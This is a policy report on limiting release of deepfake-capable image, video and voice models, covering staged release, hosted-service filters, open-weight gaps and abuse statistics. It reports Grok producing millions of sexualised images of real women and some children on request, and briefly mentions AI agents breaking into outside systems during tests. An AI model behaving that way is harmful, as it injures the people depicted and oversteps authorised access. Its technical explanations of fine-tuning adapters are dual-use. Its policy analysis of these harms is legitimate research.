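# Restricting the Release of Powerful Generative Models and Open-Source Deepfake Tools

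## What deepfake-capable models are and what it means to release one

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. People have faked photographs since photography began, but deepfakes are made with generative models, which are programs that extract statistical patterns from very large collections of pictures, film or speech and produce new material that fits those patterns. Much of the concern is about sexual uses. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude material of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that depicts children sexually, and in some countries the legal definition includes wholly synthetic depictions. Fraudsters also clone voices, and political operatives make deepfakes of their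 opponents.

One response to deepfakes is to take them down and prosecute the people who make them. Another is to restrict access to the models before the fakes are made. A company can withhold a new model or offer it only through a service it supervises. Governments and platforms can try to limit the publication of models, and of tools built on them, that anyone could otherwise download and run at home.

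### How a model produces a likeness

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures from the web and adjusts the model until it can predict that noise well enough to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, with the user's text steering each step. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds and removes CSAM online, explains that software splits the text into small pieces, which the model matches to visual concepts from its training data, such as shapes, textures and objects. The model can combine these concepts freely, so if it has one concept for nudity and another for a certain face, it can put the two together even if its training data held no such picture.

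Video models apply much the same procedure to a sequence of frames at once, so that a face stays the same from one moment to the next. A voice-cloning model typically reduces a recording to a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds, then uses them to generate speech in that voice from any text the user types.

Celebrities may appear in a model's training data so often that a name alone is enough to produce the face. For anyone else, the user has to supply the likeness. Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, redraw part of a single picture. Users can also train the model a little further on pictures of the person. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), people misused the first powerful open image model in 2022 mainly to target celebrities, but within about a month researchers had released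 a method that could teach a model a new face from three to five pictures. After that, a few social media or school photographs were enough to make someone a target.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it without asking permission. The file can be small enough to fit on a phone. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, has 860 million weights, according to *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). At two bytes per weight, its file is less than two gigabytes.

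Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a small set of examples to add or strengthen an ability. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains far fewer numbers. If one layer of a model is a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all million of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the altered model runs on W + BA. The two smaller tables contain only 16,000 numbers, which are saved as a small add-on file called an adapter. The adapter does nothing without the base model, but together they can produce a new subject or style.

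The IWF reports that a few dozen pictures and an ordinary home computer are enough to make an adapter for a specific child in minutes. Adapters run offline and are easy to share, so deleting one from a website does little about the copies people already have. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on one dark web forum, some of them trained on images of known abuse victims.

### From withheld to fully open

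*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the common division between open and closed release with six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The table below leaves out staged release, because it is a timetable for moving between the other levels, and splits downloadable models into gated and ungated.

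| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What the developer can block or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | All use | Everything |
| Hosted website or app | Outputs in reply to inputs | Each request and result, by account | Requests, results and accounts; can change or withdraw the model |
| API | The same, from the customer's own software; sometimes fine-tuning | Requests by customer, though not always the person behind them | As above, plus limits on volume |
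| Gated download | The weights, after approval | Who applied | Can refuse applicants, but cannot recall copies |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | Download counts at most | Can delete its own download page |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | The same | The same |

A developer loses much of its control over a model when it moves from offering access through an API to letting people download it. Until then, every image is generated on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, suspend accounts, or retire the model if it turns out worse than expected. Once someone downloads the model, any filters run on that person's machine, outside the developer's control.

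Gating a download changes this only a little. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because approved users can share their screens, their credentials or the file itself, but she still considers it a barrier worth having. She also says hardware limits who can run downloadable models, since the largest ones will not run on consumer machines. That is a fair point about language models, but hardware limits offer little protection against a two-gigabyte image model.

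Developers can make a model more open at any time but can't reverse that decision. This is the argument for staged release, which means giving access in steps with a review between them. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied misuse as it went. A developer can only keep to such a schedule if the weights don't leak. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its hosted launch, as Solaiman notes.

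Writers on this subject, including the IWF, often call any model that people can download "open source". Strictly, most such models are open-weight, meaning that the weights are public while the training data, and sometimes the code, stay private. The weights are all anyone needs to make a deepfake, so releasing the data and code as well seems to add little to the risk of deepfakes, but it seems to make it much easier for outsiders to check how a model came to be capable of making them. For example, outside researchers could find CSAM in LAION-5B, the web dataset behind the early Stable Diffusion models, because its makers had published it.

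### From the developer to the audience

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with an open-weight model may never deal with the company that trained it. Kamachee and colleagues describe the steps from the model's release to the deepfake's spread. A developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI publishes weights on a model-hosting platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people share models and adapters. Modifiers download the weights, fine-tune them for sexual content and upload the results, often to the same platforms, where others modify them again. App operators put a modified model behind a simple website or chat bot. The user uploads a photograph, and the resulting deepfake spreads through social media, messaging groups or sites that specialise in such material. Users with some technical skill skip the app and run models on their own computers.

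There are few developers of capable models and few large hosts, while modifiers, apps and users are numerous and easy to replace, which is why Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosts as the bottlenecks. To test how concentrated the supply is, they picked the ten most popular families of open-weight video model on Hugging Face in October 2025 and counted how often each appeared in searches of sexual and non-sexual communities. On Civitai and an archive of its content, a single family accounted for 62 per cent of the hits for sexual models and 41 per cent of those for non-sexual models. Search hits are a rough measure, and the count covers sexual content in general, which the researchers use as a proxy for non-consensual content, but a share that large would probably still be high after correcting for considerable error.

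The supply chain also depends on businesses that don't develop or run the models. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind AI-made NCII into 11 kinds, which create the images, distribute them, help people find them, supply infrastructure or bring in money. The list includes search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. Rules could target any of these, since an app store can refuse a nudification app and a payment processor can cut off its income. The paper criticizes existing measures for targeting different parts of the supply chain without specifying which. Several US state laws, for instance, punish the "creation" of such images without making clear whether the creator is the person who typed the request, the operator of the app or the company that trained the model.

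With a hosted model, one company can control every step from the user's request to the published image. In December 2025, users of X generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, whose replies appeared directly under other people's posts. At the time, xAI owned the model, the interface and the social network, so it could have intervened at any step.

### The scale of the harm

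The most detailed counts concern children. In January 2026 the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse had risen by 26,362 per cent, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The IWF later corrected the second figure to 3,443, which makes the rise 26,385 per cent. Because the starting count was only 13, the percentage shows little more than that such videos were rare in 2024 and common a year later.

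The total grew much less. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, from its annual report, gives 8,029 criminal AI images and videos for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, so the total grew by roughly a seventh, while still images fell by about a third. Offenders seem to have switched from still images to videos, and the IWF's analysts say they have observed this too. The IWF adds that its count depends on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and that the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed.

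The number of AI-generated still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. AI material is still a small part of the foundation's work. In 2025, it confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports, and 491 of these, fewer than one in 600, contained realistic AI material.

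American figures are far larger and much harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public, logged 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, with no information that anyone could act on. Of the rest, NCMEC's *The work never stops* attributes more than 12,000 to CSAM that companies found in training data, and just over 7,000 to users who generated or possessed AI-made material. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) attributes months of public misunderstanding to the reporting form, where a single checkbox covers all these things and more, so the 1.5 million is not a count of deepfakes.

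Surveys can count cases that are never reported to hotlines. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) cites a study across 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports to the service involved images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

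For adults, the figures are older and mostly measure demand. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to the websites of 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in September 2023. Sexual and political abuse also overlap. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

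The evidence on fraud and political deception consists mainly of individual cases. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about 25 million US dollars after a video call on which the other participants were deepfakes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a cloned voice of President Biden that discouraged them from voting in the primary. In India's 2024 election, campaigners used open models to address voters by name in synthetic videos. Some accounts written after the vote found that the feared confusion had not materialised and the technology had mostly helped politicians speak to voters in more languages. These cases show that the methods work, but not how often people use them, and NTIA warned that precise estimates of such risks are hard to produce.

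### Two controls that are easy to confuse

Restricting the deployment of new, powerful models involves the handful of companies that build them, which can withhold a model, stage its release or keep it on their own servers. Limiting the open release of deepfake-capable tools is broader, covering weights, adapters and nudification software of any age and size, and involving hosts, modifiers and hobbyists as well as large developers. Both kinds of restriction apply to a new open-weight video model, which is perhaps why people confuse them.

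A model can be weak by general standards and still produce harmful deepfakes. In December 2017, Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into nude pictures with small face-swap programs by independent developers. A 2019 "undressing" app had more than 95,000 active users. Ding and colleagues point out that these early fakes, though less realistic, severely harmed the women they depicted. Thresholds based on model size exclude such tools. NTIA's report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights). It acknowledged that no downloadable text-to-image model of the time had even ten billion, so its definition excluded the models behind the abuse it described.

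Limits on open release do not cover deepfakes made with closed models. The sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, the fake Biden call came from a proprietary voice-cloning model, and Grok is a hosted service. Offenders who make CSAM, however, tend to avoid such services. The IWF has seen advice on dark web forums against using cloud-based models, and in some cases bans on members who used them, for fear that the activity could be traced. Controls on hosted models would therefore have the least effect on the most careful offenders.

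Restricting new models achieves less where existing ones are already good enough for misuse, as they largely are for still images. But realistic abuse video was almost absent from the IWF's records until better models appeared in 2025, so holding back those models might have delayed its spread. The delay would have been short if open models trail commercial ones by only several months, an estimate the IWF cites.

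The marginal risk of releasing a model, meaning the harm the release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, varies with the type of harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this test in 2024 and judged that open models had clearly worsened the problems of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It thought open models might add little to the risk from political deepfakes, because closed services could already produce them.

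## Withholding a new model or releasing it in stages

A developer that delays a model can use the time to test it, build software that recognises its output, and warn likely targets of fraud or abuse. The delay also gives legislators a chance to act. The best-known delay was OpenAI's with GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, says the company wanted to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let the public get used to such systems.

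A delay also postpones misuse, but only until someone else releases an equivalent model. If a company holds a model back for two years and a rival publishes the weights of an equally good one after six months, the company has postponed misuse by six months at most. The delay is shorter, or there is none at all, if a commercial service sells the same ability in the meantime or abusers can manage with older tools. Preparations made during the delay can stay useful for longer. A new law or a bank's new security check still helps after the rival's release, though a detector may not if it recognises the output of only one model.

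### GPT-2

GPT-2 generates only text, so it cannot make deepfakes, but OpenAI documented its release more fully than the developers of the voice and video models discussed below documented theirs. OpenAI announced four sizes of GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions, which wrote more coherently, to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

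OpenAI seems to have adopted this timetable later. According to MIT Technology Review, the company at first withheld the full model, then changed its position in May to what it called a staged release. Some researchers thought the original decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 during the delay, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, and OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's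 staff also monitored public forums. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly soon after the announcement, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. They acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

After nine months, OpenAI still considered its detector too inaccurate to use alone, although it recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, a detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and only 990 human ones.

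By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their weights that August, over two months before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2* reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter version using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It argues that many others could do the same and that such models were the best available means of countering generated text. Larger models were public by November, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

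OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, and there is little evidence that this prevented much harm. People had hardly misused the smaller versions already available. The delay did produce useful research. Before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, and it remained largely unable to find out because researchers tend to keep unpublished work private. Anyone planning another delay would face the same difficulty.

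OpenAI also chose its own testers. The Stanford survey recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that testers don't fear losing access for reporting something unflattering. More testers would probably find more problems, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

### Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and Voice Engine

Solaiman compared releases over time and found that large companies became less willing to publish generative models after GPT-2. By 2023 they were also cautious about releasing voice-cloning models, which are much more directly linked to fraud.

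Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) announced a model that could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording. The company suggested that the model could one day read messages to visually impaired people in their friends' voices. In a more technical announcement, Meta said that it would not publish the model or its code because of the risk of misuse. Instead, it released audio samples and a research paper explaining how to build a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real speech. If criminals can't get Voicebox and clone voices with another model, such a classifier is of limited use to a bank unless it also detects that model's output. Later in 2023, Meta put a demonstration of a successor, Audiobox, online with watermarks in its output.

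Meta withheld Voicebox's weights, but its published paper probably made the model easier for other researchers to match. In October 2024, Chen, Niu and colleagues released *F5-TTS*, a voice-cloning model, with its code and weights. They trained it on the same task as Voicebox, filling in a missing stretch of speech using the surrounding audio and the full text, and reused several of Voicebox's settings. Training took a little over a week on eight Nvidia A100 processors, which would cost around $3,000 to rent at about $2 an hour each.

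Researchers usually compare these systems on intelligibility and likeness. For intelligibility, speech-recognition software transcribes the generated speech, and the score is the percentage of words it gets wrong. For likeness, speaker-verification software compares the clone with the original speaker and gives a higher score the closer they match. Chen and colleagues list results for a set of 40 English samples, on which Voicebox had an error rate of 2.03 per cent and a likeness of 0.64. *MaskGCT* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open model of the same name that autumn. The model made more errors, at 2.63 per cent, but its likeness of 0.687 was slightly higher than the 0.68 for real recordings. By these measures, open models caught up with Voicebox after 15 or 16 months.

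Others caught up with Microsoft's VALL-E 2 much faster. Microsoft announced it in June 2024 and said it had reached "human parity", meaning its speech scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness on two standard datasets. *VALL-E 2* (2024) warned that people could use the model to impersonate a specific speaker or fool voice-identification systems, and Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or expand public access. The company's project page, *VALL-E Family*, still said so in July 2026.

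F5-TTS appeared four months after VALL-E 2 and had an error rate of 2.42 per cent and a likeness score of 0.66, compared with 2.44 per cent and 0.643 for VALL-E 2. The two systems were tested on different subsets of the same recordings, so these small differences mean little. In a separate listening test, people rated F5-TTS's English speech slightly more natural than real recordings and almost as similar to the target speaker. Chen and colleagues, who developed F5-TTS, saw the same danger as Microsoft and called watermarks and a detection model "imperative", but in the same paper they announced that they had released everything.

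OpenAI used its delay in releasing Voice Engine partly to issue warnings. In March 2024 it described the model, which needed a 15-second sample to clone a voice, and let a small group of partners use it. Neowin reported that OpenAI had decided not to make the model public. OpenAI was already using Voice Engine to produce the preset voices in its own products, so it was withholding only the ability to add new ones. It urged banks to stop using voices to verify their customers, which was good advice whether or not it released the model. A year later, Voice Engine was still not widely available. Anyone could already download XTTS, an open model from 2023 that cloned voices from a few seconds of audio, but OpenAI published no scores showing how much better its own model was.

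Commercial services were selling voice cloning throughout this period. One of them generated the voice in the fake Biden calls of January 2024, seven months after Meta decided to withhold Voicebox. Keeping one company's model private does little to stop an offender who is willing to use another company's hosted service.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft (2025) openly released VibeVoice, a voice model that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers. By 5 September, Microsoft had removed the code, saying that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it didn't specify how. Volunteers had already put a backup copy online. When Microsoft released a real-time version later that year, it supplied a fixed set of voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes and asked users who wanted a different voice to contact its staff. This restricts less than withholding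 the whole model. Most uses of synthetic speech don't require a particular person's voice, so a developer can publish the speech generator while holding back the part that copies voices.

### VASA-1 and Sora

In April 2024, Microsoft demonstrated VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a recording of speech into a video of the person talking. Biometric Update noted that releasing it would allow almost anyone to make a deepfake video. Microsoft said on the project page that the videos still contained identifiable flaws, but that it would not release a demonstration, a product or further technical details until it was "certain" that people would use the technology responsibly. No developer can be certain of that with a public tool, so this condition delayed the release indefinitely.

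Two months later, a group led by researchers at Fudan University published Hallo, an open model that also makes a portrait speak. Hallo was much slower than VASA-1, which generated video in real time, but someone preparing a fake in advance doesn't need that speed. In 2025, Microsoft used VASA-1 in an experiment that let users of its Copilot assistant talk to a fixed selection of animated characters. As with the later VibeVoice release, users could not supply a stranger's likeness.

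OpenAI's video model, Sora, went from a limited preview to a public service in ten months. OpenAI announced the model in February 2024 and gave access to some artists and film-makers, and to testers who looked for ways to produce misinformation and other harmful content. In November, some of the artists protested about their treatment by posting an online tool that let anyone use Sora through their access. OpenAI, which was still running the model on its own servers, cut off the tool's access within hours.

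OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers in December 2024, but at first let only a small number of them upload pictures of people because it was still working on protections against deepfakes. That same month, the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo, a video model with 13 billion parameters. OpenAI had shown Sora generating a minute of video, while HunyuanVideo's clips lasted about five seconds, which is still long enough for a sexual deepfake. OpenAI had spent ten months on testing and safeguards, but by the time Sora was available to the public, anyone could download a capable model and adapt it to make sexual content.

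### How far open models trail closed ones

| Withheld model | Announced | Roughly comparable open model | Interval | What became of the withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Weights published in November 2019 |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | MaskGCT and F5-TTS, autumn 2024 | 15–16 months | Meta put a successor online as a demonstration |
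| Sora | February 2024 | HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | 10 months | Hosted service from December 2024 |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | XTTS, 2023, of uncertain quality by comparison | None | Limited to partners a year later |
| VASA-1 | April 2024 | Hallo, June 2024, but slower | 2 months | Used with a fixed set of characters in 2025 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | MaskGCT and F5-TTS, autumn 2024 | 3–4 months | Still withheld in July 2026 |

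These intervals are rough because the models differ in speed, output length and quality. They also start from the announcement, when a company may already have had the model for months.

Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models more systematically for general language models. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

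The gap between closed and open models was once much longer. SemiAnalysis calculates that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023. They then matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap.

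None of these figures measures how well a model generates images, video or voices. A three-month gap in general ability can't simply be applied to deepfakes, because a model that is excellent at mathematics may be unable to produce a face, while a small specialised model can copy a voice very well. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) described two open voice models as at or near the state of the art, but said that many of the best systems were still unavailable. ByteDance's Seed-TTS, one of the unavailable systems, scored 0.79 for likeness on an English test in the results that Chen and colleagues collected, compared with 0.67 for F5-TTS and 0.73 for real recordings. Once a clone scores higher than a genuine recording of the speaker, however, further improvement on this measure may make no difference to a victim on the telephone.

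Delay can be useful even when the gap is short. Three months may be enough to test a model and give banks or schools some warning, although few legislatures could pass a law in that time. A developer that wants to wait longer depends on its rivals' restraint. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In their example, Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The example shows that one company's caution can guarantee little, though not that R1 was equally dangerous, since general benchmarks and weapons tests measure different things.

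Özcan and colleagues propose common standards under which developers would release a model's weights only after showing that they could keep the risks acceptably low. They see a possible precedent in OpenAI's 2025 decision to delay an open-weight language model for further safety tests. OpenAI released the model that August, but it had set the tests itself, and no outside body could have stopped the release.

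### Delay by government

A government can impose the same delay on several companies at once, which no single developer can do. The United States took steps toward this in 2026, at a time when AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Its measures concerned the most capable general-purpose models and were not aimed at deepfakes.

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and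 national security, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

These events show that a government can stop an American company from offering a hosted model, as Anthropic's were, even after its release. No order could recall the weights of an open-weight model once people had downloaded them, so a review of such a model has to take place before publication to prevent anyone from getting the file.

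The American review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, criticises this exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, which feared that officials would restrict Chinese open models. One of Meta's closed models, Muse Spark 1.1, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this should not exempt it from the same scrutiny. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November 2026, so the public can't easily check how the policy works.

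One objection to reviewing open-weight models is that anyone can remove their safeguards, so criminals will not use the version that officials approve. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to exempt closed models from review. His argument supports testing both kinds but only partly answers the objection. Reviewers of an open-weight model would also have to test what it can do after fine-tuning has removed its safeguards, because its developer will have no way to intervene later.

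MacCarthy also argues that the government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open model by acting against the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. This is more plausible for very large language models, which few people can run at home, than for deepfake tools, since an image generator can fit on a phone and a voice model can be even smaller. The voice model F5-TTS has only 336 million parameters, so a review limited to models with high general capability would probably never cover it.

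## Offering a model only as a hosted service

While Meta and Microsoft withheld their voice models, other companies sold voice cloning and image editing from their own servers, where they could use controls against misuse.

### The controls, from sign-up to withdrawal

A provider can first control access to a hosted model when users sign up. It may ask for nothing, for an email address, or for a payment card or identity document. Stricter checks deter casual abusers and give the police a name to follow up. They don't establish whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use, and a determined offender can sign up with someone else's details.

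Limits on uploaded photographs mainly protect private people, because the user has to supply their likeness. A provider can refuse all photographs of real people, compare uploads with a list of known abuse images, or use software to estimate whether someone looks under 18. Refusing all photographs of real people also prevents users from editing their own holiday pictures. Many providers therefore accept faces and ask users to confirm that they have permission, but users can lie.

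Prompt filters check the user's text against banned terms or run it through a classifier, a program trained to sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. They cost little to run and catch blatant requests. But a request to change someone's clothes can be harmless or abusive depending on the accompanying picture, which a text-only filter doesn't check.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. The developer fine-tunes the image model, or the language model that passes requests to it, on examples of such requests. The trained model can consider the words, the photograph and the earlier conversation together, but it may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

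Output classifiers check the generated picture, regardless of what the user typed. They are good at detecting nudity but can't determine whether the person shown consented, because a swimsuit picture of a professional model looks much like one of a classmate who never posed for it. The provider also has to set a threshold for blocking pictures, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmless pictures along with more harmful ones.

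Several layers of filtering work better than one because an abusive request has to get past all of them. If a prompt filter misses one abusive request in ten, and an output classifier misses one in ten of the resulting pictures, the two together miss one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are unrelated. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a subtle request tends to produce a subtle picture, so the combined miss rate would lie between one in a hundred and one in ten.

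The remaining controls respond to misuse after it happens. Reviewers can use logs to find patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user who keeps altering photographs of the same woman, but only if the company pays someone to review them. Suspending an account stops that user only until they open another, so its effectiveness depends on the sign-up checks. Withdrawing a feature stops everyone from using it, including legitimate users, and doesn't remove copies of its output already in circulation.

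OpenAI combined most of these controls in DALL-E 2, an image generator introduced in April 2022. The company removed explicit pictures from the training data, admitted users gradually from a waiting list, filtered their prompts and refused uploads that contained realistic faces. In May, after users had made three million images, OpenAI said it had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of those they had downloaded or shared publicly. Its reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags as violations, which would be at most about 450 images even if users had downloaded or shared all three million. The figure excludes violations the software missed, and people who had waited for access had a reason to follow the rules.

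OpenAI relaxed the rules that September. It allowed uploads of faces, saying that its filters had improved, and ended the waiting list. By then Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for about a month.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can mention the account in a reply to somebody else's post and ask for a change to the picture there, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. A single message on X was therefore enough to make and spread a sexual deepfake. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else.

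xAI had early warnings. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public on X, an article that Ding and colleagues cite. In August the company added a "spicy mode" for sexual content, and in December it opened image editing to all users. Use exploded on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. According to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

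How many of these were sexual depends on the definition. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample and scaled up the result. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, had already analysed a sample from the last week of December, using a Google model to describe each picture. Fontana and colleagues collected their images after X had introduced restrictions.

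| Source | Sample | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing (including swimwear) or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
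| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | 19 February to 27 March | The user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

Applying the Times's share to all 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH counted 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period and put the number of sexualised ones at about three million, including images of men and children. In a one-day analysis reported by TechSpot, the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share higher, at 85 per cent.

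CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is based on 101 pictures in its sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is a central estimate, and CCDH's definition was broad enough to include pictures that would not count as CSAM under some countries' laws. Bouchaud manually reviewed the pictures of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

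Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess consent. Some users were surely altering pictures of themselves, but this probably changes the totals little. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed.

### What the company changed

X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. An apology circulated in early January, but Grok had generated it at a user's request and xAI itself stayed silent, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

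On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people in images. About a week later, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal.

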